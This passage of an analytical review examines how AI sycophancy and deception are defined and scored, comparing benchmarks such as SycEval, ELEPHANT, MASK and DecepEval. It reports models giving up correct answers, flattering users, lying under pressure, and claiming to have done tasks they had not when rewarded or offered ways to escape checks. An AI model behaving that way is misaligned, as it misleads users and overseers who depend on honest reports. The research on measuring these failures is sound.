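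Legislators can decide what a word means in their own laws, but not what researchers mean by it. Companies take part too. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in California. They halted it after child-safety advocates and other groups objected that the matter belonged in the legislature, but a bill, SB 1119, built on its framework. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups complained that many of the bill's limits on chatbot outputs lacked clear standards. These groups had an interest in weaker limits, but they were right that companies can't follow a rule if nobody can tell which replies break it.

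Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, and that we should ask instead whether it is satisfactory. This seems correct for a definition that only announces how someone will use a word. But evaluators usually make factual claims along with their definitions, and those claims can be false. The hospital assumes that patients come to harm when the chatbot abandons correct answers. If its patient records showed that most of the harm came from dangerous drug combinations that the chatbot had never mentioned, the definition would have failed its purpose.

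A definition can also serve one purpose at the expense of another. The accuracy prompt that cut Gemini's sycophancy score also made it mishandle personal disclosures far more often. Wallach and colleagues say evaluators should examine, among other things, *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens when people use a measure.

Developers could also choose definitions that make their models look better. For example, model X might give up correct answers in 12% of conversations and offer unearned praise in 30%, while model Y gives up correct answers in 25% and offers unearned praise in 4%. X's developer could then define sycophancy as giving up correct answers and advertise 12%, while Y's developer defines it as unearned praise and advertises 4%. Both definitions are reasonable and both scores are accurate, but a hospital that chose Y for its lower score would get a chatbot that gives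 up correct answers about twice as often as X.

Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure distorts evaluations. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who said that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. It also describes how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it announced its own model's results. Both cases concern capability tests, and neither involved choosing a convenient definition, so they are better evidence that companies have a motive to distort evaluations than that they use this tactic.

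A written definition makes the tactic easier to catch. If both developers release their transcripts, a critic can apply each developer's definition to the other's transcripts. Committing to a definition before seeing any results would also help. The hospital can protect itself more simply by writing its own definition and testing both models against it.

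## Whether sycophancy measures agree with one another

Models X and Y in the last example swap places when the definition of sycophancy changes, and researchers have reported a real case that looks much the same. Google's Gemini came out as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark called SycEval and as the least sycophantic on another called ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues cite this reversal as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours. Psychologists call it the *jingle fallacy* to assume that two tests measure one thing because they share a name. (The *jangle fallacy* is the opposite mistake, of assuming that two things differ because their names do.)

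The causal view predicts that models that score higher for caving in will mostly score higher for flattery too. Operationalism gives no reason to expect this.

### How the two benchmarks produce a score

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) ask a model mathematics and medical questions and have a simulated user dispute the answers. This is the older test on which Pulipaka and colleagues compared two judges. The objections come in four strengths. The weakest is a plain contradiction, and the next three cumulatively add a claim of expertise, a justification and a made-up citation. Some objections come after the model's answer and others before it. GPT-4o marks each answer right or wrong against a reference, and any change in the mark counts as sycophancy.

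SycEval calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong "regressive". Its overall rate is the sum of the two, much as with the any-change rubric. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, which would make it a failure, but in SycEval it leaves the model with the correct answer. In their own survey, they treated moving from an incorrect to a correct answer after pushback as the opposite of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that scoring answer changes can also miss sycophancy, because a model that keeps its correct answer passes even if it praises the user effusively.

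Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, wanted to measure sycophancy where there is no correct answer to give up. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others, and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. The benchmark covers four forms of it:

- validation, or reassuring the user about their feelings or point of view
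- indirectness, or hedging where clear guidance would help
- framing, or accepting the assumptions in the user's question without challenging them
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

The prompts include 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where other users decided that they had. For the first three forms, GPT-4o gives each reply a yes or a no, and it does the same for replies that people wrote. The score is then

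score = share of the model's replies flagged − share of human replies flagged

On the advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, and the difference gives an average score of 0.50. A score of zero means that the model is as affirming as the people who replied, but they are not a neutral standard because many were Reddit users. For moral sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues presented 1,591 conflicts, once from each side, and found that models judged neither party to be at fault in 48% of them on average.

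A score of 0.50 on ELEPHANT and a score of 50% on SycEval are different kinds of number, whether or not the two benchmarks measure the same behaviour. Scores with the same label can also measure different things. An earlier version of ELEPHANT, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), measured five behaviours instead of four, including advice that only helps users cope with a situation they could change.

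### Gemini at both ends of the ranking

Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. The two models could easily differ in how sycophantic they are, so the reversal would be weak evidence about the benchmarks even if it were clear.

SycEval and ELEPHANT rank models more similarly when changes from a wrong answer to a right one aren't counted as sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall rate of SycEval's three models, at 62.47%, but 53.22 points of that were such corrections. Its rate of right-to-wrong changes was the lowest, at 9.25%, compared with 14.40% for ChatGPT and 18.31% for Claude. Leaving out corrections, as Pulipaka and colleagues do when the user has given a good reason, therefore puts Gemini lowest in both rankings. The two still disagree about ChatGPT and Claude, since Claude 3.7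 Sonnet scored lower than GPT-4o on all 11 of ELEPHANT's measures.

Even the right-to-wrong rate is hard to compare between models, because it depends on how many first answers were right. Suppose two models each abandon 20% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones when a user objects. Out of 100 questions, the first model initially gets 80 right. It changes 16 answers from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, for an overall sycophancy score of 32%. The second initially gets 40 right and changes 8 answers from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, for a score of 56%. The less accurate model has a much higher overall score but half the right-to-wrong rate, which is Gemini's pattern on SycEval. Fanous and colleagues' three models faced different mixes of items, so a similar effect may explain part of Gemini's result. Dividing the right-to-wrong changes by the number of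 right first answers, as the hospital did, would give 20% for both models.

Calling Gemini "least sycophantic" also slightly overstates its results on ELEPHANT. It had the lowest or joint lowest score on seven of the 11 measures, but it came sixth out of 11 models for validation on advice questions.

Cheng and colleagues don't report correlations between their measures, but anyone can calculate them from the published scores. Indirectness on the advice questions correlates at about 0.85 with indirectness on the Reddit posts, so that trait seems to carry over between the two kinds of prompt. The correlation for validation is about −0.14, even though the rubric and the judge are the same. Two models account for most of the difference. Gemini validates about as much as other models on advice questions, but no more than people do when the user has behaved badly. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 does the reverse.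 The correlation among the other nine models is about 0.5. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only eleven models, several of which share a developer.

On the dispositional view, the curves for Gemini and Qwen appear to cross, and whether the user is in the wrong is one feature of the context that evaluators should vary. An operationalist would say that the two sets of prompts define two constructs, but this doesn't explain why indirectness carried over so well between them.

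### Three tests on the same models

Running the tests on identical models would be more informative. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good replies, and later stages train it on preferences between replies, sometimes followed by tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues tested each copy with SycEval (counting only changes from right to wrong answers), ELEPHANT, and an older test of how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated.

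| Model | Test | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | SycEval | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| | Opinions | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | ELEPHANT | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | SycEval | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| | Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| | ELEPHANT | 52.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | SycEval | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| | Opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
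| | ELEPHANT | 47.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |

Instruction tuning lowered the SycEval score of all three models and raised their other two scores. It taught the models to keep correct answers, but apparently also to echo opinions and reassure people. This is the clearest evidence so far that the tests don't all measure the same underlying quantity.

The base models make this evidence less decisive than it looks. A base model is not trained to hold a conversation, so it may drop a correct answer because its replies are erratic rather than because it is deferring to the user. Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent replies, which helps, but a coherent reply can still be erratic. They also had to prompt the base models differently on ELEPHANT.

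The tests agree better after instruction tuning. By the final stage, all three scores had risen for OLMo 3 and all three had fallen at least slightly for SmolLM3, while Tülu 3's scores moved in different directions. Among the finished models, OLMo 3 is the worst on SycEval and ELEPHANT and ties for worst on opinions. Three models can't establish much, but a reader using any one of the tests to decide which model to avoid would have picked OLMo 3.

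(Yang and colleagues' SycEval is not quite the original. They took the mathematics questions from a different collection and used a newer OpenAI model as the judge, so their percentages should not go in one table with those of Fanous and colleagues.)

### What researchers count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues sorted their 70 papers by whether the model responds to the user's views or to the user as a person. They also sorted them by whether it does so openly, as in outright agreement or praise, or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. A paper can fall into more than one of the four resulting categories. Two of the researchers classified the papers separately and agreed 88.3% of the time.

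| | Views: checkable claims | Views: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

SycEval belongs in the cell with 44 papers. ELEPHANT mostly covers opinions and feelings. Only one paper examined implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for someone's essay without saying so. This may be the kind of sycophancy that should most worry the teacher who wants honest comments.

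The 106 researchers in the survey read a one-line description of each behaviour and rated it from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All had published on sycophancy or a related topic, and 47 had written one of the reviewed papers. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.184, compared with 0.960 for the average of all 106 researchers' ratings.

These two numbers may sound as if they conflict, but the second follows from the first. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

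kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.184 and k = 106, this is 19.5/20.3, or 0.96. A panel of five would reach only 0.53. The 0.96 means that another 106 similar researchers would together put the 24 behaviours in nearly the same order. It doesn't mean that individual researchers agree with one another, because averaging over enough people cancels out much of their disagreement.

The low figure also needs careful interpretation. This type of reliability treats two people as disagreeing if one rates everything a point higher than the other, even if both put the behaviours in the same order. Before the analysis, Ye and colleagues also reversed the ratings of nine behaviours that they considered non-sycophantic, such as correcting the user's errors. That probably lowered the figure, because those nine had been the easiest to distinguish from the rest. The descriptions are also only one line long,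 so two researchers who rate "omits feedback that could negatively affect user's feelings" differently may be picturing different conversations. The figure of 0.184 therefore shows that one researcher's judgement is a poor basis for a rubric, but not that there are 106 concepts of sycophancy.

The disagreements also had a pattern. Behaviour directed at the user's views was rated about the same whether the model was open about it (an average of 1.13) or subtle (1.20). Behaviour directed at the user as a person averaged 1.15 when it was open but only 0.14, close to neutral, when it was subtle. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74.

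*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues, by contrast, that open praise and the quieter forms of affirmation in ELEPHANT reflect the same tendency to flatter and differ mainly in how explicit they are. If that is right, giving them separate names would be the jangle fallacy. The survey can't refute this argument, because it records how researchers use a word, and models might well combine behaviours that researchers classify separately. But the survey is useful to someone choosing a definition for a particular purpose. A company that advertises low "sycophancy" based on a test for subtle deference is using the word in a way many specialists would not recognise.

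### A scale with three factors

Researchers can also ask ordinary readers to rate a chatbot, then check which ratings tend to go together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* began with 30 statements about a chatbot, such as that it appeared eager to please, and kept the eight that worked best. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot. Their ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and trying to win the user's favour) and excitement about the conversation.

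The results support both the view that sycophancy is one thing and the view that it is several. A three-factor model fitted the ratings significantly better than a one-factor model. But the three factors correlated with each other (0.27 to 0.62 in the second study, 0.44 to 0.58 in the third), and a general factor accounted for about 70% of the variation in total scores in one of these studies and 61% in the other.

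A total sycophancy score can mislead because its factors relate to trust differently. In the second study, people trusted obsequious chatbots less (a correlation of −0.26) and excited ones more (0.24), while uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust (−0.01). The total score correlated with trust at only −0.08, so someone who saw only the total would conclude that sycophancy has little to do with trust. The third study found much the same.

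The general factor is weaker evidence for a common cause than it appears. The second and third studies combined conversations from a chatbot instructed to flatter the user and one instructed to challenge the user, and those instructions alone would make the factors correlate. A reader's general liking for a chatbot could also influence all of their ratings of it. In addition, the studies measured correlations across conversations. To rank models, evaluators need to know whether the factors correlate across models, which these studies have not tested.

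### Details of the prompt that change the score

Measures sometimes disagree because of details that nobody set out to study. Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came afterwards (56.52%), and they attributed the gap to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noted in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the objections also differ in content. An objection that comes first has to name a rival answer, because the model hasn't said anything yet, while the two weakest objections that come afterwards only tell the model that it is wrong.

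Gupta and colleagues tested the missing version, a later objection that names an answer, on small open models in five set-ups. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five set-ups, and models gave in less to early objections than to late ones, by 14.3 to 33.1 points. Early objections still had more effect in one of the other two set-ups, and the last showed no significant difference.

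The effect of naming an answer is especially clear in one set-up, Llama 3.1 8B on SycEval's own kinds of questions. Adding a named answer to the two weakest objections raised the rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points. It made hardly any difference to the two strongest, which already named one.

The second detail, the placement of the format instruction, matters more for comparing models. Benchmarks usually tell the model how to format its answer, for example as a single letter, so that a program can grade it. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, caving then rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, and the smaller shift was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two models' shifts was (p = 0.0059, meaning that chance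 alone would produce a difference this large about six times in a thousand). When they repeated the experiment with free-form answers and moved exactly the same words, caving fell by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and did not change for Qwen3-4B.

The formatting instruction shifts different models' scores by different amounts, so two laboratories with the same questions, rubric and judge could rank the same two models differently if they put the instruction in different places. Gupta and colleagues did not test any frontier models, which may be less sensitive to its placement.

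Bridgman's working rule handles this case fairly well, since under it any detail that changes the result belongs in the description of the procedure. But it is more natural to say that moving an instruction disturbs the measurement than that it creates a new kind of sycophancy, and this assumes that the procedure measures something separate from itself. On the dispositional view, that is the model's response to the objection, with the other features of the prompt held fixed.

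### A test that marks agreement as right or wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to design a test that would not count justified agreement as sycophancy. The test, Meta's SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each labelled for whether the user's claim is sound. The judge places each reply on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if the claim needed correcting and the model failed to challenge it. This is in effect the fourth position, since they chose a definition, *inappropriate agreement*, and built the rubric to match it. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 replies, although the raters had discussed their disagreements before settling on their final labels.

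Rates of inappropriate agreement across 14 models ran from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average rate was 34.2% when the simulated user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% when the user seemed moderately open, and 14.0% when the user seemed very open. The models thus responded to a graded feature of the context, much as the dispositional view would predict.

Another such feature is the information the model has about the user. Many assistants now keep a profile of each user and read it before replying. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile that matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase from a matching profile was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the gap between those two models is about 21 points wider with such a profile than without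 one. A laboratory that tests without profiles would miss this.

SycoDrift also shows how hard it is to control the context. Each message was supposed to use one of seven tactics, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. Two AI judges who didn't know which tactic was intended both found it in 75.7% of the messages they checked, but they agreed that it was the main tactic in only 23.3%. Separate curves for each tactic, based on these labels, would therefore mostly describe mixtures of tactics. The profile results don't depend on the labels, because every model received the same messages with and without the profile.

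### Looking for a common cause inside the model

Correlations do not show whether caving in and praise have the same source. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, examined this question inside several open models. They separated three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim even though the model knows the answer, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In one of their examples, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model can agree, call the user brilliant, or both.

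As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged these lists over examples that contained a behaviour, averaged them over examples that did not, and subtracted:

w = average(h with the behaviour) − average(h without it)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, and w is a direction that separates the two groups. They then compared the directions using an index that is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement almost coincided (0.99), so these layers seemed to encode only that the model was agreeing. By layer 25 the two directions were nearly at right angles (0.07). The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 with both throughout.

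Finally, they added a multiple of each direction to the model's internal numbers while it was answering. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly affected its praise, while adding the direction for praise increased praise but hardly affected agreement. The pattern also appeared in two smaller models.

Praise barely changed in this experiment, which could have given the causal view close to its best support. The result also supports leaving justified agreement out of a sycophancy score, because the models represented true and false agreement differently even though the replies could look identical.

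The two behaviours could still have a common cause even if changing one doesn't change the other, because one feature of training could have strengthened two separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only that sycophancy is not a single mechanism, and they say the behaviours may share other structure that their method can't detect. Their examples were also rather artificial. They added the praise to the replies themselves and didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, so the direction they found may represent compliments in general.

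Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggest that sycophancy could be a mixture of more basic traits, and that the mixture could differ from case to case. In four small models, they found that the direction for sycophancy lay closest to the one for extraversion. They had not yet tested whether changing the traits changes the sycophancy, so the evidence is only suggestive. *Gotta Catch them all* makes the related point that two models can get the same score for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict, and that the same fix may not work for both.

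In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of researchers agreed that the primary cause of sycophancy is preference training, which rewards models for replies that people like. Recent evidence casts some doubt on this. Before any preference training, Yang and colleagues' three models already scored at least 92% as high on every sycophancy test as they did after it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences and found that people favoured the more agreeable reply, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Preference training may still add to sycophancy in larger commercial models, whose training data nobody outside the companies can inspect.

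### Whether training against one form reduces the others

Developers would like one fix to work for every form of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B to reduce one form at a time. For each prompt, they took two of the model's replies, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and trained the model to prefer whichever matched what people had done. The scores below are for advice questions, and a score of zero matches the human level.

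| Training | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Against validation | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Against indirectness | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Against framing | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

Training against validation halved indirectness, and training against indirectness removed nearly all the excess validation. We would expect this on the causal view if the two were symptoms of one cause. But both kinds of training may instead have taught the model a brisker style, which would lower both scores without changing how much it defers to users. The moral sycophancy results slightly support this second explanation, because the model cleared both sides of a conflict 75% of the time after training against indirectness, up from 68% before. Training against framing barely reduced framing itself, so we can't tell from it whether framing shares a cause with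 the other behaviours.

For users, it matters more whether reducing factual sycophancy also reduces flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested two Llama models that other researchers had tuned for truthfulness, a method known to reduce sycophancy about facts. In the 8B model, validation on advice questions hardly changed (from 0.59 to 0.56). In the 70B model, it fell from 0.56 to 0.18, but framing stayed about the same. The method clearly failed in one model and partly succeeded in the other, so developers can't count on it to reduce flattery.

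Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write rubrics for 20 harmless-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose these values because judges applying them were likely to favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to show more of it and another to show less. All 20 copies trained to show more of a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, by 2.95 percentage points on average (39.88% against 36.93%). The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", so a developer could raise a model's sycophancy score with a rubric that never mentions sycophancy. When the researchers used 20 values picked at random, some of the copies trained to show more of a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, and others less often.

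These experiments make a single sycophancy score hard to defend, but they don't show that every rubric measures something different. Validation and indirectness seem loosely related, and giving up correct answers seems fairly separate from both. It would help if evaluators published one score for giving in on factual questions and another for social flattery, and left justified corrections out of both.

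## Whether deception and honesty can be scored from behaviour alone

A model that gives up a correct answer to please a user may also be deceiving that user. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates deception with a model that names Intel as the company behind the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD once the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer. A judge can score this change as sycophancy by comparing the two answers. Whether it is also deception depends on the definition. Some definitions require the model to believe the answer is Intel, or to want the user to believe something false, while others require only that the answer misleads.

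Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. If deception requires them, nobody can score it without first establishing what a model believes and intends.

### Definitions with and without beliefs

Wu and colleagues, adapting a definition from psychology, say a model deceives when it makes a "deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate" facts so that someone will believe, or go on believing, what the model takes to be false. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, wanted a definition that is "agnostic to assumed beliefs". They look for output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency. But their definition still depends partly on what the model believes, since one of their examples of misrepresenting reality is "knowingly false information".

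Their experiment helps explain why they thought they could score deception from behaviour alone. They adapted a party game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two factions. The model plays the hidden leader of one faction, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. The prompt tells the model which side it is on, so establishing that it had the correct answer doesn't require a theory of machine belief. But lying at least once is a low bar. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and a model that lies one time in ten has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of lying at least once in 30 trials. Bluffing is also part of the game, so it is debatable whether a false answer wrongs anybody.

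Other definitions are narrower or broader than these. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, intending the receiver to believe it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output as deceptive if it systematically creates or sustains false beliefs in people, whatever the cause.

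Suppose a car dealer's chatbot is selling a car that has been in a crash, and it treats every customer the same way. The table applies three of these definitions to four versions of the story.

| Case | Lying (Ren and colleagues) | Deception (Wu and colleagues) | Deception (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the dealer's records wrongly show no crash, and the chatbot says there was none | No | No | Yes |
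| Lie under instruction: the records show the crash, the dealer orders the chatbot to deny it, and it does | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Lie under incentive: the records show the crash, the dealer only promises a reward for each sale, and the chatbot denies the crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading omission: the records show the crash, and the chatbot, asked about the car's condition, truthfully says that it passed its last inspection | No | Yes, if deliberate | Yes |

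The lie under instruction is only a probable case because the chatbot may be following an order without caring what the customer believes. If each case made up a quarter of the chatbot's conversations, and the doubtful cases counted, the chatbot would score 50% on the first definition, 75% on the second and 100% on the third.

In the first three cases, the chatbot's reply could be identical, so a judge would also need to see the records and the dealer's instructions to tell the cases apart. Scoring deception "from behaviour" can mean judging a single reply, or comparing what a model says with what it was told and with what it says in other circumstances. Most recent benchmarks make these comparisons.

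### Asking the model what it believes

Ren and colleagues set out to separate honesty from accuracy. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, they pressure the model by giving it a reason to say something else. An AI judge extracts the model's claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

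Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), a difference that a benchmark combining accuracy and honesty would have missed.

Some of the drop in honesty may come from how the score is calculated, though. The honesty score is the share of *all* examples in which the model doesn't lie, so examples where it has no consistent belief to contradict count as honest. Larger models gave consistent answers more often. In a hypothetical example, a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 questions and contradicts 20 of those beliefs, while a large model has consistent beliefs on 90 and contradicts 30. The large model contradicts its beliefs less often (33%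 against 40%), but its honesty score is lower (70% against 80%).

Ren and colleagues pay less attention to intent. They tried to build it into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. They did ask GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its statement had been true, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell its statement was false, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, because a model that was only playing a role would give the same answers.

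In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest that many of these models may be acting. In one MASK prompt, the model is a guard at a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured the president that all was well. MASK's procedure would label this response dishonest, but it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All but one rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question hints that something is odd, so the models may not have treated the prompts as implausible without it.

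A prompt can also change what a model believes instead of tempting it to lie. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, even though it contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

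MASK's overall score also combines different kinds of lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six types of prompt. In some, the user asks for disinformation outright or wants the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, which is close to lying under instruction. In others, the situation makes a lie convenient, or the model has already said something false and has to decide whether to stand by it. The last type is most relevant to an employer who worries that an assistant will cover up its own mistakes, and who would learn more from six separate rates than from their average.

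### Changing the incentive while keeping the facts

Evaluators can avoid asking about beliefs by giving the model the relevant facts. In one *DecepEval* task, a software tool reports that a file does not exist, and the judge checks whether the model nevertheless claims to have downloaded it. The benchmark has 1,532 tasks from 28 professional fields, each in two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. The neutral version contains only routine requirements. The induced version adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to escape checks or a conflict between goals. The effect on a model is

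Δp = p(induced) − p(neutral)

where p is the share of tasks in which the model deceives. A model that simply misreads error messages should do so about equally often in both versions, so a large rise is hard to explain as honest error. Deception in this sense is a propensity, because it varies with incentives.

The nine models' rates rose most in long tasks with many steps, by 55.73 percentage points on average. Grok 4.5 went from 3.09% in the neutral version to 99.64% in the induced one, and Claude Opus 5 went from 58.29% to 83.33%, so Grok looks far more honest than Opus in the neutral version but less honest in the induced one. The rise alone would be a poor basis for comparing them, because Opus started high enough that its rate could rise by at most 41.71 points.

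The neutral rates are harder to interpret because an agent may learn early on that a result is out of date and lose track of this by the time it writes its report. Opus's 58.29% could therefore include many such lapses. The AI judge agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100 tasks, but this does not rule out the problem, because a transcript shows what the agent was told and not what it was still keeping track of when it wrote the report.

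Some of the inducements are also close to orders. In one, a department requires the agent to preserve an earlier conclusion without reopening the review. If the agent then hides contrary evidence, it is acting more like the car chatbot when it lied under instruction than when it lied under incentive.

Wu and colleagues looked for deception without any inducement. They gave 16 models invented lists of who can contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. They call their first measure deceptive intention. In its simplest form it is

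log(share correct when the answer is yes / share correct when the answer is no)

for questions of equal difficulty. A model that gets 90% of the "yes" questions right and 45% of the "no" questions scores log 2, or about 0.69, and a model with no lean either way scores zero. Reversed versions of the questions cancel out any liking for the word "yes" itself. Their second measure, deceptive behaviour, is the probability that a model gets a long question wrong but a shorter, related one right in the same conversation.

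Wu and colleagues accept that a consistent false belief could raise the first measure and that random guessing could raise the second. They treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. For most models, both scores rose as the questions got harder.

A more ordinary explanation is that a model might follow short chains correctly but assume a connection exists when a chain gets too long. It would then lean towards "yes" and contradict its own answers to the short questions, and it would do both more often as the chains grew. This bad shortcut wouldn't require the model to want anyone to believe anything. Wu and colleagues measure intention as a consistent lean in the answers, which is much weaker than the deliberate attempt in their definition.

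### Measuring the effect on the listener

If deception is whatever leaves people with false beliefs, evaluators can measure those beliefs directly. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had AI models play both sides of four kinds of conversation, including a house sale, an appeal for charity and a bargaining game. They scored the conversations with five measures of deception and had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations for comparison.

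| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive an AI judge finds each remark | 0.584 | 0.272 | 0.471 |
| Falsehood count | Share of remarks that are false | 0.609 | 0.167 | 0.398 |
| Deception count | Share of remarks that the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 | 0.170 | 0.395 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move | 0.738 | 0.327 | 0.392 |
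| Belief misalignment | How far the listener's beliefs move away from the truth | 0.788 | 0.512 | 0.362 |

Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If one remark from the seller raises this to 90%, the buyer's belief has moved by 0.4, which is the regret, and is 0.4 further from the truth, which is the misalignment. If the seller instead admits that there is no garage and the buyer's estimate falls to 10%, misalignment is −0.4 but regret is still 0.4, so a truthful seller scores as badly on regret as a misleading one.

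The choice of measure also changes which conversations look deceptive. The charity appeals had the lowest falsehood count of the four tasks but the highest belief misalignment, presumably because a fundraiser can mislead people without saying much that is false.

Belief misalignment came closest to the human ratings, which suggests that people care about the effect on the listener. With only 60 conversations, though, its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. The speaker knew the facts in every conversation, so the raters never had to decide whether an honest mistake counts as deception. An AI model played the listener, and real buyers might be harder to fool.

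Measures of this kind can catch omissions, which most benchmarks don't test for. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three, including the sycophancy benchmark ELEPHANT, touch on statements that are true but misleadingly framed. They suggest that every test of factual claims should have a version that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts. It is hard to decide which facts are relevant, because a car dealer's chatbot can't mention every scratch, though most people would expect it to disclose a crash.

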